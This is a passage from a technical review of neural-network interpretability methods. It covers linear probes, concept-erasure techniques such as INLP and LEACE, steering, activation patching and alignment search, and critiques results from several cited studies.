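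Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word embeddings. They took the 7,500 most "male" and 7,500 most "female" words, ranked by position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", plus 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated the male from the female words perfectly before INLP, with 54.4% accuracy after ten rounds, and with 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man", left accuracy at 80.7%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

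However, the labels in this experiment came from a single direction, "she" minus "he", which was one of the ten that the researchers removed by hand. A classifier could still recover most of the labels without it, because other directions correlated with it. The number of directions that must be removed can therefore be large even when the variable depends on only one.

### Refitting the probe after one removal

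Many researchers remove only the probe's own direction, run the rest of the network, and take a small loss of accuracy as evidence that the network didn't need the variable. In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang checked whether removing that direction removes the variable.

The networks learned three tasks. The first, parity, was to report after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far was odd. The second, S₃, was to track which of six possible orders three objects were in through a series of rearrangements. The third was to report how deeply brackets of two types were nested, with 11 possible values from 0 to 10.

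Jiang used five kinds of network: a transformer, the recurrent networks LSTM and GRU, and Mamba and Mamba-2, which also carry a running state from token to token. Each had four layers and activations of 128 numbers. Jiang trained each kind of network four times on each task, for 60 runs in total.

In 58 of the 60 runs, a probe refitted after one direction was removed stayed within 0.02 of its original accuracy. Both exceptions were Mamba networks trained on parity, and accuracy fell substantially in only one of them. Refitted probes also recovered when Jiang removed all K − 1 directions in the original probe's weights (ten for bracket depth).

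On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. The size of the loss therefore cannot show whether a network depends on a variable. A large loss may only mean that later computation relied on the particular direction removed.

Sometimes removing a direction barely changes the activation. Jiang fitted the probes to standardised coordinates, then divided each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to return to the original scale. This gives large weights to coordinates that hardly vary. In a pretrained Mamba network, activations varied no more along the resulting parity direction than along a random one, and removing it lowered the network's accuracy by 0.02%.

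The size of these losses in the four-layer networks is less clear. The main text reports losses of no more than 4.9% for parity and S₃, but an appendix lists losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.

### Removing up to 100 directions

Jiang then ran INLP at the first layer where the variable became readable, with a limit of 100 directions. As a control, the same number of random directions was removed at the same layer. The loss in the table is

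loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (normal accuracy − chance)

so 0 means no damage and 1 means the network is reduced to guessing. The numbers are averages over four runs, with standard deviations for the loss.

| Task | Network | Directions removed | Refitted probe's accuracy | Network's loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 66% | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
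| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 51% | 0.46 ± 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 86% | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Parity | GRU | 100 | 65% | 0.78 ± 0.40 | 0.02 |
| S₃ | Transformer | 96 | 19% | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.04 |
| S₃ | Mamba | 97 | 22% | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.01 |
| S₃ | Mamba-2 | 77 | 18% | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.02 |
| S₃ | LSTM | 100 | 56% | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.00 |
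| S₃ | GRU | 100 | 35% | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Brackets | Transformer | 100 | 31% | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Brackets | Mamba | 100 | 45% | 0.70 ± 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Brackets | Mamba-2 | 100 | 40% | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Brackets | LSTM | 100 | 42% | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Brackets | GRU | 100 | 38% | 0.90 ± 0.05 | 0.64 |

Jiang concludes that the networks depend on what the probes read. The contrast with random directions is large on parity and S₃, but two features of the experiment weaken the conclusion.

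The removal was often incomplete. INLP finished before the limit in all four runs for only three of the 15 combinations. After 100 removals in the LSTM trained on parity, a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy, yet the network's own accuracy had fallen almost to chance. That drop can't have come from parity becoming unreadable. Jiang found the same problem with removing a single direction.

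The other weakness is that, for parity and S₃, the variable usually became readable only at the last layer. Only a rescaling and the output step follow that layer, and the output step is nearly a linear probe itself. If no linear probe can read the variable there, the network can hardly output it correctly, so we would expect a large loss.

One Mamba run seems to contradict this. INLP removed only 23 directions to bring the parity probe's accuracy down to 51.4%, and the network lost no accuracy. Jiang takes this as a case where the network solves the task although parity is linearly unreadable at that layer. But this was the last layer, so the output step must still have received information about parity. The output step may have relied on the overall size of the activation, which the rescaling step uses, or the refitted probe may have missed a remaining direction that encoded parity.

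On the bracket task, removing 100 of 128 directions does a lot of damage even when they are random. The comparison at 32 directions is fairer:

| Network, bracket task | Loss with 32 INLP directions | Loss with 32 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| GRU | 0.73 | 0.14 |

The refitted bracket probes' accuracy of 31% to 45% also overstates how well they read depth, because guessing the most common depth at each position is already right 24% of the time. Guessing uniformly at random among the 11 depths would be right 9% of the time.

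### Larger, pretrained networks

Jiang repeated the test on two small pretrained language models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, after training them further on the same tasks. Their activations have 768 coordinates, and the limit was 256 directions.

| Task | Model | Refitted probe's accuracy | Model's loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 54% | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.02 |
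| Parity | Mamba-130M | 64% | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 42% | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Brackets | Mamba-130M | 49% | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.10 |

A loss of 0.89 on parity means accuracy fell from about 99% to 56%. The results varied so much between runs that Jiang doesn't treat the weak result for the four-layer Mamba as a property of that architecture.

Only 4 of these 16 runs reached chance before the limit. Jiang therefore calls the losses a lower bound on the damage that complete removal would do. But the losses could also overstate the effect of losing the variable, because INLP removed as many as 256 directions, some of which may have held other information that the model needs.

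In both Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, removing the bracket probe's direction did the most damage four layers before the layer where the probe was most accurate. In Mamba-130M, the probe's accuracy peaked at 99.0% in the last of 24 layers, where removing its direction made the model lose 0.7% of its accuracy relative to chance. Four layers earlier, the model lost 46%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Because removing one direction doesn't make the variable unreadable, these results show where the model is sensitive to a change in that direction, not where it depends on the variable.

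### When no linear probe can work

*LEACE* (2023), a paper by Nora Belrose and colleagues, shows that a variable is linearly unreadable if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the variable.

With two values, this follows from the logistic regression used throughout. Let p be the share of examples with y = 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations for y = 1 and y = 0. A probe that ignores the activation has w = 0 and always outputs p. At that point, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to w is

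−p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

If the two averages differ, the slope isn't zero, and a small step towards m₁ − m₀ improves the probe. If they are equal, the slope is zero. Because the problem is convex, a point with zero slope is the minimum, so the best probe ignores the activation. Belrose and colleagues proved the same result for any number of values and any convex loss.

When a variable's classes have equal average activations, a linear probe can't lower its loss by using the activations, but a simple threshold may still predict the variable accurately. Suppose a single coordinate is 1 in 90% of cases with y = 1 and −9 in the rest, and is −1 in 90% of cases with y = 0 and 9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gives the coordinate a weight of 0, but guessing y from the coordinate's sign is right 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about the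 AUC, which is 0.81 in this example. Checking a few simple thresholds after an erasure is therefore worthwhile, in addition to refitting the probe.

The condition also limits how many directions must be removed. Two averages lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and K averages fit into K − 1 dimensions. Projecting out the directions in which they differ makes them all equal. Belrose and colleagues compared this method with INLP on 18 parts of speech in BERT's 768-coordinate activations. Their method removed 17 directions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe trained afterward on INLP's output still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

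How many directions are enough depends on the labels as well as on the network. For the trained SUBLEQ network, the limits would be:

| Variable | Labels | Directions that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| Branch decision | Yes or no | 1 |
| Program counter with eight possible values | One class per value | 7 |
| Memory value | One number | 1 |
| Memory value | Eight bits | 8 |
| Memory value | One class per value | 255 |

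For a memory value labelled as one number, the result applies to least-squares regression, where removing the covariance between the activations and the number reduces the best R-squared to 0. Other probes may still read individual bits. Labelling the same value with 256 classes could require removing 255 of the network's 256 dimensions.

The true number can be lower than K − 1 for a variable with K classes. If the averages for all 11 bracket depths lay on a straight line, removing one direction would be enough. But averages computed from data contain small errors that push them off the line, so the number of directions removed will almost always be the maximum. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) reports exactly K − 1 in all its tests. The spread of the averages along each direction is therefore more informative than the number of directions.

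### Ten directions or a hundred?

Bracket depth has 11 values, so removing ten directions is enough to make it unreadable to a linear probe, provided they are the encoding directions, those in which the average activations at each depth differ. INLP instead removes decoding directions, which come from a probe's weights, and it reached its limit of 100 in every bracket run. Refitted probes also still worked after Jiang removed all ten directions in the probe's weights.

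In the two-coordinate example from the start, the activation is (y + n, n), so the encoding direction, (1, 0), differs from the best probe's weights, (1, −1).

| Direction removed | What is left | Can a new linear probe read y? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding direction, (1, −1) | y + 2n, up to scale | Yes |
| Encoding direction, (1, 0) | n | No |

Removing the decoding direction removes the combination in which the noise cancels, but the remaining combination still contains y. INLP therefore needs a second round, which removes everything left, including n. This gives a count of two directions, even though the average activations for different values of y differ along only one.

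The probe's penalty λ also affects how much of the variable remains readable after the first round. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a new probe is right 60% of the time when the original probe had no penalty, 57% when λ was 4, and 51% when λ was 100. With λ = 100 and a test set of 1,000 examples, INLP would probably stop after one round, because 51% is too close to chance to distinguish from it.

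With unlimited data and least-squares probes, we can calculate the number of rounds exactly. Let C be the covariance matrix of the activations and a the encoding direction of a two-valued variable. The weights of the first probe are C⁻¹a. After k rounds, INLP has removed every combination of

C⁻¹a, C⁻²a, …, C⁻ᵏa

and it stops once a itself is one of those combinations. The number of rounds equals the number of different variances among the principal directions in which a has a component.

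Suppose five coordinates each equal y plus independent noise. If the noise is equally strong in all five, INLP stops after one round. If the five noise levels are all different, INLP takes five rounds and deletes the whole activation. In both cases, the average activations for different values of y differ only along the direction with equal entries, so removing that direction would be enough to stop a linear probe from reading y.

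Real activations have a different variance along almost every principal direction. With enough data, INLP could therefore keep removing directions until almost none are left, even for a yes-or-no variable. In practice it stops when the remaining signal is too weak to detect, so more test examples will tend to produce a higher count. The parity runs took 66 to 100 directions on average, and this is a simpler explanation for that count than parity occupying that many dimensions.

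Jiang suggests a different reason, that wide activations hold redundant copies of the variable. The paper's example is an activation (y, y) and a probe that uses only the first coordinate. But with the penalty that Jiang used, the probe would weight two identical copies equally, so projecting out its direction would remove both. Copies survive a removal if they have different amounts of noise, but even then, projecting out the encoding direction alone would remove them all.

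### Other evidence that the count misleads

In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of directions INLP removes can change even when the information in the activation doesn't. Their activation is (S + aN, N), where S and N are independent Gaussian variables and the label is the sign of S. INLP removes one direction when a is 0, but two when a is nonzero, whatever the penalty. Mixing N into the first coordinate loses no information, because subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first recovers S. For any a, there is one direction whose removal makes the label unreadable.

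In simulations with a large sample, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs without mixing and took at least two rounds in all 20 runs at each of five mixing strengths. Jin and colleagues were responding to researchers who had counted tens of probe directions in video models and concluded that physical variables were distributed. They don't dispute the other evidence from those researchers, such as the observed effects of changing the activations.

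The embeddings that Ravfogel and colleagues had used for gender also needed far fewer removals. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only one direction, the difference between the two class averages, which made gender about as hard for a linear classifier to read as 35 rounds of INLP did. The single removal also changed the similarities between other words less. Most of INLP's effects on the embeddings came after gender was already linearly unreadable.

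*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a probe that detects whether a language model's answer is correct. RLACE searches for the direction whose removal most harms newly fitted probes. Removing that one direction brought the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models. After 32 rounds of INLP, the AUC was still between 0.58 and 0.75.

Better probes probably won't solve this problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) made conditions as favourable to the probe as possible, and the probe still gave weight to features other than the one it was meant to detect. In the two-coordinate example, the probe puts weight on the noise because doing so makes it more accurate.

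### Removing the variable and little else

Projecting out the encoding direction makes a variable unreadable, but it also deletes anything else along that direction. LEACE avoids some of this damage. For a two-valued variable, with μ for the average activation and w = C⁻¹a for the probe's weights, it computes

h′ = h − a × w·(h − μ) / (w·a)

LEACE uses the decoding direction to estimate the variable, then subtracts the estimate along the encoding direction. For the activation (y + n, n), the estimate is y, and subtracting it from the first coordinate leaves (n, n). Deleting the encoding direction would leave (0, n). Both methods remove y, but LEACE keeps the noise in the first coordinate. With σ = 2, LEACE changes the activation by an average squared distance of 1, compared with 5 for deletion.

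When a variable has more than two values, LEACE first rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in all directions. It then projects out the directions in which the average activation differs between values, and undoes the rescaling. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear method makes a variable unreadable with a smaller average squared change to the activations.

Two methods that remove the same number of directions can damage a model by very different amounts. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, once with LEACE and once with an ordinary projection of the same rank. For LLaMA 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with the ordinary projection. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. If they had used only the ordinary projection, they would have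 greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part-of-speech information.

For the SUBLEQ network, it would make sense to use LEACE to make the program counter unreadable and INLP only for comparison. Removing at most seven directions from a 256-dimensional activation would disturb the other variables much less than removing a hundred.

### Where the guarantee ends

LEACE's guarantee applies to the distribution from which its averages come. If new programs have different averages from the programs used to fit LEACE, the variable can become readable again. Small subsets of the same data can also have different averages. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, gender is unreadable across a whole set of biographies, but a classifier trained only on nurses' biographies might still detect it.

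Othello-GPT is an extreme case of this problem. It represents discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, so its average activations for black and white discs can be identical over all turns. LEACE would then have nothing to remove, but a linear probe could still read the colours on black's turns alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore also studies the stricter condition that the averages match within each class of the main task. For a program counter, one could require equal averages separately on steps that jump and steps that don't.

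The averages are also estimates, and small errors in them can leave a weak signal. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) handles this by using separate examples to fit the erasure, train the new probe and test it. It also compares erasure with a method that only shrinks activations along certain directions. Shrinking them to a hundredth of their size doesn't make them unreadable, because a new probe can multiply its weights by 100. Only the penalty on large weights or limited numerical precision could prevent this.

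A later layer can make a removed variable readable again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examined AION-1, a transformer trained on images and other measurements of galaxies. The study used LEACE to remove one direction for a galaxy's spatial extent from the output of the first block. One layer later, a linear probe could read the extent again. Later layers receive information only through that output, so some information about the extent must have survived in a form that the linear erasure didn't remove.

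Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE one layer at a time when they removed part-of-speech information. They erased the variable at one layer, ran the next layer on the changed activations, and then fitted a new erasure to its output. They worked in this order because each erasure changes the activations that later ones receive, so erasures fitted on the unchanged network might not work when applied together.

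### What nonlinear probes can still read

Classes with equal averages can still differ in many ways that a nonlinear probe can use. Suppose a coordinate is Gaussian noise with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 when y = 0 and 3 when y = 1. Because the averages are equal, logistic regression gives the coordinate a weight of 0, and even the best single threshold is right only about 62% of the time. A probe that uses only the coordinate's distance from zero is right 74% of the time, because values more than about 1.6 from zero are more likely to come from y = 1.

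After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe embeddings, a linear classifier predicted gender no better than chance, but Ravfogel and colleagues found that a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance. The failure of one nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

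Jiang compared linear and nonlinear probes on unchanged activations, and the nonlinear probes were at most 0.75 points better at the layers that mattered. This comparison reveals little about what survived INLP, because the linear probes were already more than 99% accurate and left almost no room for improvement. Fitting nonlinear probes after the removal would be more informative.

Later methods try to remove nonlinear traces as well:

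- *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a small neural network as the probe and moves each activation to where that probe is undecided between the two values. It then trains a new probe and repeats. The direction of the move can differ from one activation to the next, so there is no fixed number of directions to count.
- *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) first removes K − 1 directions with a version of LEACE, then searches for a further projection that makes the whole distributions of the classes similar, not just their averages. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the variable but also more of everything else.
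- *MANCE* (2026) combines LEACE with a step that equalises the classes' covariances, which would deal with the example of unequal spreads, and then repeatedly removes what a nonlinear probe finds.

The best recent erasure results bring probe accuracy close to chance. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from representations of biographies, then trained three kinds of nonlinear probe that hadn't been part of the main evaluation. These probes recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Probes could still identify the person's profession 73% to 75% of the time. On another dataset, one of the three probes scored 7 points above the baseline.

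None of these tests can rule out that another probe would succeed. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a variable from every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the activation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, an activation could contain the variable in encrypted form, which no probe could read without the key. For a SUBLEQ program the generating process is known, so a researcher can at least calculate every variable that an erasure is supposed to leave intact and check each one.

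## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe that reads the branch decision in a SUBLEQ network supports only the claim that the decision is readable. Two stronger claims each need their own test.

| Claim | Test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The variable is readable | Fit a probe and compare it with baselines | The probe does no better than the baselines |
| Changing the variable changes the output | Shift the activation along a direction, or copy part of it from another run | The output stays the same |
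| The network's normal computation passes through the variable | Copy values from runs that differ only in that variable, and compare the new output with what the variable predicts | The output stays the same or follows something else |

An intervention may trigger a computation that the network never performs on its own, so a changed output isn't enough to show that the network normally uses what the probe reads.

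### Removing the variable

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how the output changed. For example, they removed part of speech from BERT's activations, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and compared the predictions with the original ones. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the predictions, so a property that a probe reads with 85% accuracy may well matter more to the network than one it reads with 97%.

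A large effect from removing a property with INLP doesn't prove that the network uses that property. In the parity experiments, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance even though a new probe could still read parity. A small effect is ambiguous too. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may have another way to reach the same answer.

### Adding a direction

Steering means adding a vector to the activation while the network runs:

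h ← h + αu

The direction u determines what changes, and α determines by how much. Using a probe's weights as u can change more than the variable. Take the two-coordinate activation (y + n, n) again, with y = −1. Adding (2, 0), which is along the encoding direction, gives (1 + n, n), exactly the activation for y = +1 with the same noise. Adding (1, −1), which is along the decoding direction, gives (n, n − 1). The probe reads +1 in both cases, but after the second edit, a later layer that reads only the first coordinate gets n instead of n + 1, which is half the intended change.

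Steering along probe directions can still work well. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on the move lists of 94 million online chess games. The model's input never included the board, but 99.9% of the moves it recommended were legal. Linear probes on its activations predicted whether each square was empty and, if not, which of the 12 kinds of piece stood on it.

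For each test position, Davis and colleagues found the piece the model was most likely to move. They subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on its square, then measured how much probability the model gave to moves that would be legal if the piece were gone.

| Edit | Average probability of moves that are legal without the piece |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Vector from a linear probe | 88.8% |
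| Vectors from sparse autoencoders | About 41% |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 12,288 features for activations with 768 coordinates. The average probability was 88% after the linear probe's edits and 41% after the autoencoder's, though the paper's abstract calls these figures success rates. The model also scores 41% with no edit, because it already put some probability on other pieces' moves. The autoencoder's edits therefore barely raised this average, while the linear probe's edits closed about four fifths of the gap to 100%.

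This score could be close to 100% even if the model still represented the square as occupied. An edit that only stopped the model from moving that piece would shift the probability to the other pieces' moves, most of which are legal on both boards.

One of Davis and colleagues' examples is more convincing. After white moved a pawn to e4 and black moved one to d5, the model put 75.8% of its probability on white capturing the d5 pawn. They then edited four squares so that black seemed to have advanced the neighbouring pawn to e5 instead, where it blocks white's pawn. After the edit, the model put almost no probability on moving the blocked pawn and 76% on moving a different one. The edit changed only black's pawns, so it can't have worked just by deleting white's pawn from the activation.

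Earlier board-game experiments offer similar evidence. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) removed pieces from 5,000 boards in the same way, and at best 92% of the model's moves were legal on the edited board. Some of these moves were illegal on the original board because they went to occupied squares, as we would expect if the model now represented those squares as empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), editing the discs in Othello-GPT made it predict moves that were legal only after the edit.

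As a control, Davis and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as the probe's. The model's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vectors. A random vector in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction that later layers read, so the probe's vector for another piece or square would be a stricter control.

The best layer for reading a variable isn't always the best layer for editing it. In a preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, while edits worked best between layers 3 and 7 and became less effective after that. The researchers suggest that late edits fail because the model has already used the board for its next steps. Probes can still read a variable after the model has used it, so the layer where they are most accurate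 is a poor guide to where the model uses the variable.

### Copying from another run

Activation patching copies an activation from one run (the donor) into another. The new values come from a real run, so there is no strength α to choose.

The earlier pair of SUBLEQ states differ only in cell 26. In the current run, the machine writes 5 into cell 27 and continues at 12. In the donor run, it writes 0 and jumps to cell 0. We can copy the activation at the counter's token after some layer from the donor run into the current run.

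| Next counter | New value of cell 27 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | The later layers don't take the branch decision from this token at this depth |
| 0 | 5 | The token supplies the branch decision or the next counter |
| 0 | 0 | The token also affects the subtraction |

An output of 0 and 5 would be especially informative because neither run produces it. It would mean that the patch had changed one variable without changing the other.

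Copying a whole activation transfers everything in it. To test only what a probe reads, a researcher can copy just the component along the probe's direction. With w for the probe's weights scaled to length 1 and h′ for the donor's activation, this is

h ← h + (w·h′ − w·h)w

Barez and colleagues describe the same swap for probes with several weight vectors, which together span a subspace. If the output shifts towards the donor's, the subspace contains something the model can use.

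A probe's subspace may not be the best one to swap, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace from the swaps themselves. The researcher first writes down a simple program that might describe what the network does, and then looks for a rotation Q that puts one of the program's variables into a few chosen coordinates. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each chosen coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The swap is

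h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh + DQh′]

To make the swap, the method rotates both activations, replaces the chosen coordinates with the donor's, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts Q until the network's output after a swap matches the program's output when its variable changes in the same way.

Grant and colleagues used DAS on their counting networks. One candidate program counts up as tokens come in, counts down as the network outputs the same number of tokens, and stops at zero. If the count is 3 in one run and 5 in another, swapping the counts should make the first run produce two more tokens. In the recurrent networks, they found a single count that behaved this way.

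The transformers instead recomputed the answer at each step from all the earlier tokens, so there was no running count to swap. Both kinds of network were over 99% accurate, so accuracy doesn't show which variables a network stores. A SUBLEQ transformer may likewise get every step right without storing the intermediate values a researcher looks for. But failing to find those values at one token doesn't prove that they are absent from the network. In the variable-binding study, patching found the digits at tokens the probes had not covered.

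DAS also has a version of the powerful-probe problem. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a complex enough mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to follow a chosen program. This is less of a concern for Grant and colleagues, who limit the mapping to rotations and other linear functions. Testing the learned subspace on new examples and repeating the search on an untrained network are still useful checks.

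### A quotient that the output ignores

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, combined probes, ablation and patching on a task with an obvious step-by-step solution. The network receives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, and has to output the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For example, 255 = 15 × 16 + 15, so in base 16 its digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15, and its digit at position 2 is 0.

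The formula suggests that the network might compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from different random starting weights. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on held-out combinations of N and B.

Linear regressions could read every quantity in the formula. The layers here are numbered from 0 to 9.

| Quantity | Best place to read it | R-squared | R-squared from the raw values of N, B and D |
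|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | D's token, after layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ | D's token, after layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ | D's token, after layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Second output token, after layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The order seems to fit the step-by-step method, and the raw inputs alone can't explain the scores. But untrained copies of the networks were a much harder baseline to beat. Probes could already read the intermediate quantities well in them, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the quotients at D's token, training closed at most 33% of the gap between the untrained network's R-squared and a perfect 1. If the trained score at that layer was 0.95, the untrained score was already about 0.93.

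The R-squared of 0.96 is also less impressive than it seems. When D is 0 the quotient is N, and at other positions it is usually much smaller, so a rule that answers N when D is 0 and 0 otherwise would score about 0.97 over the task's full range without using the base or dividing. Scoring the probe only on positions above 0 would better test whether the activation contains the quotient.

To find out what the network uses, Darade and Thorat first stopped the output tokens from attending to D's token at certain layers.

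| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.9% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.8% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.0% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.1% |
| All | 32.1% |

Blocking layers 4 to 9 did almost no harm, although probes could still read the quotients at D's token in those layers. The output depended most on layer 1, which reads D's token after layer 0. These results fit poorly with a network that computes the quotient first and then reads it, but they don't rule this out, because probes could also read the quotients fairly well in early layers.

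In the decisive experiment, Darade and Thorat patched attention keys and values. A token's key affects how much attention it gets, and its value is the content that other tokens receive. At every layer, they replaced the keys and values that the output tokens received from D's token with those from a donor run, and left everything else alone. Each donor prompt differed from the original in only one of the three inputs and had a different correct answer.

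| Donor differs in | Output matches the original answer | Output matches the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number N | 100% | 0% |
| Base B | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position D | 0% | 99.84% |

Donors with a different N or B changed none of the answers, though they should have changed some if the output tokens had been reading N / Bᴰ from D's token. Patching layer 1 alone with a donor that differed in D produced the donor's answer 67.6% of the time, so later layers also carry some of the information about D.

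Darade and Thorat conclude only that this route carries the digit position and not the intermediate quantities. They leave open the possibility that the network computes the formula at the output tokens, after those tokens receive N, B and D separately.

The result also supports a slightly stronger claim, that whatever the probes read about N and B at D's token had no effect on the answer on these prompts. The prompts put D last, and information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the output tokens can receive information from D's token. The patch therefore covered every way for a quotient stored there to reach the answer.

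A search for the connections that the network needs supports the same conclusion. It kept 28% of the possible connections between tokens, and the reduced networks were still 93.4% accurate. In the part that all three networks shared, information about N, B and D mostly reached the output tokens by separate routes. Other sets of connections might also be sufficient, so this is only one possible account of the network.

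Darade and Thorat suggest that a quotient readable at a token where nothing uses it may be a by-product of the transformer applying the same weights at every position. A transformation that the output tokens need could also run at D's token and leave related quantities there. The high scores in untrained networks suggest that some of the readability doesn't depend on learning.

### When steering works but decoding fails

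A vector can also change the output when decoders can't find the answer in the activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. For each task, Nadaf averaged the activations at the last token over 15 prompts with worked examples and over 15 without, and took the difference, which is called a function vector. Adding this vector to the activations for a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task.

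The main decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an activation from an earlier layer. It counted as successful if the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases. Steering counted as successful if the model answered correctly more than 10% of the time at the best layer and steering strength.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
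|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

The numbers are counts of task and model combinations. In the most striking of the ten exceptions, steering made Llama-3.1-8B name the right capital 88.0% of the time, while the logit lens found the capital at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

Nadaf then trained nonlinear probes with one hidden layer, and control probes on shuffled labels. In five of the ten exceptions, the real probe recovered the answer and did clearly better than its control. For the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 9B, for example, the right letter was among the probe's top ten predictions 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control and 8.1% for the logit lens.

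Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder tried, but this is weak evidence that the information isn't there. Three of them concern the colours of objects, and there are so few common colours that the control probes ranked the right one in their top ten in 88% to 99% of cases. The real probe had to beat its control by 5 points, which is impossible if the control scores 99%. Nadaf also didn't try an ordinary linear probe trained to predict the answer.

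Steering and decoding are also scored differently. Steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the next few tokens, up to five for capitals, while the logit lens is checked for one particular next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output. Even after steering, it decoded the capital in at most 7.8% of cases. If that figure includes the last layer, the steered model must usually have given the capital later in its answer or begun it with a different token from the one being checked. Part of the gap between 88.0% and 5.6% could therefore come from the scoring.

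Another explanation is that the vector contains the task and not the answer. When Nadaf applied the output step to the vectors themselves, the top 50 tokens were almost all unrelated to any correct answer. A vector that amounts to "name the capital" doesn't need to contain "Paris", because it can act at an early layer and later layers can then look up the answer. Mistral's instruction-tuned model behaved this way. Adding the vector for object colours raised the logit lens score from 1.2% to 91.8%, so the answer became readable once steering had made the model compute it. To test fairly for what the vector changes, a probe would have to predict which task the model is doing.

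*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which probed language models on written maths problems, gives a clearer case of information that is present but hard to read. At the last token of the prompt, a standard probe for the last digit of the largest number was right 40.8% of the time, the same as always guessing the most common digit. Probes read a copied digit perfectly at its own token, but did no better than chance from three tokens later onward.

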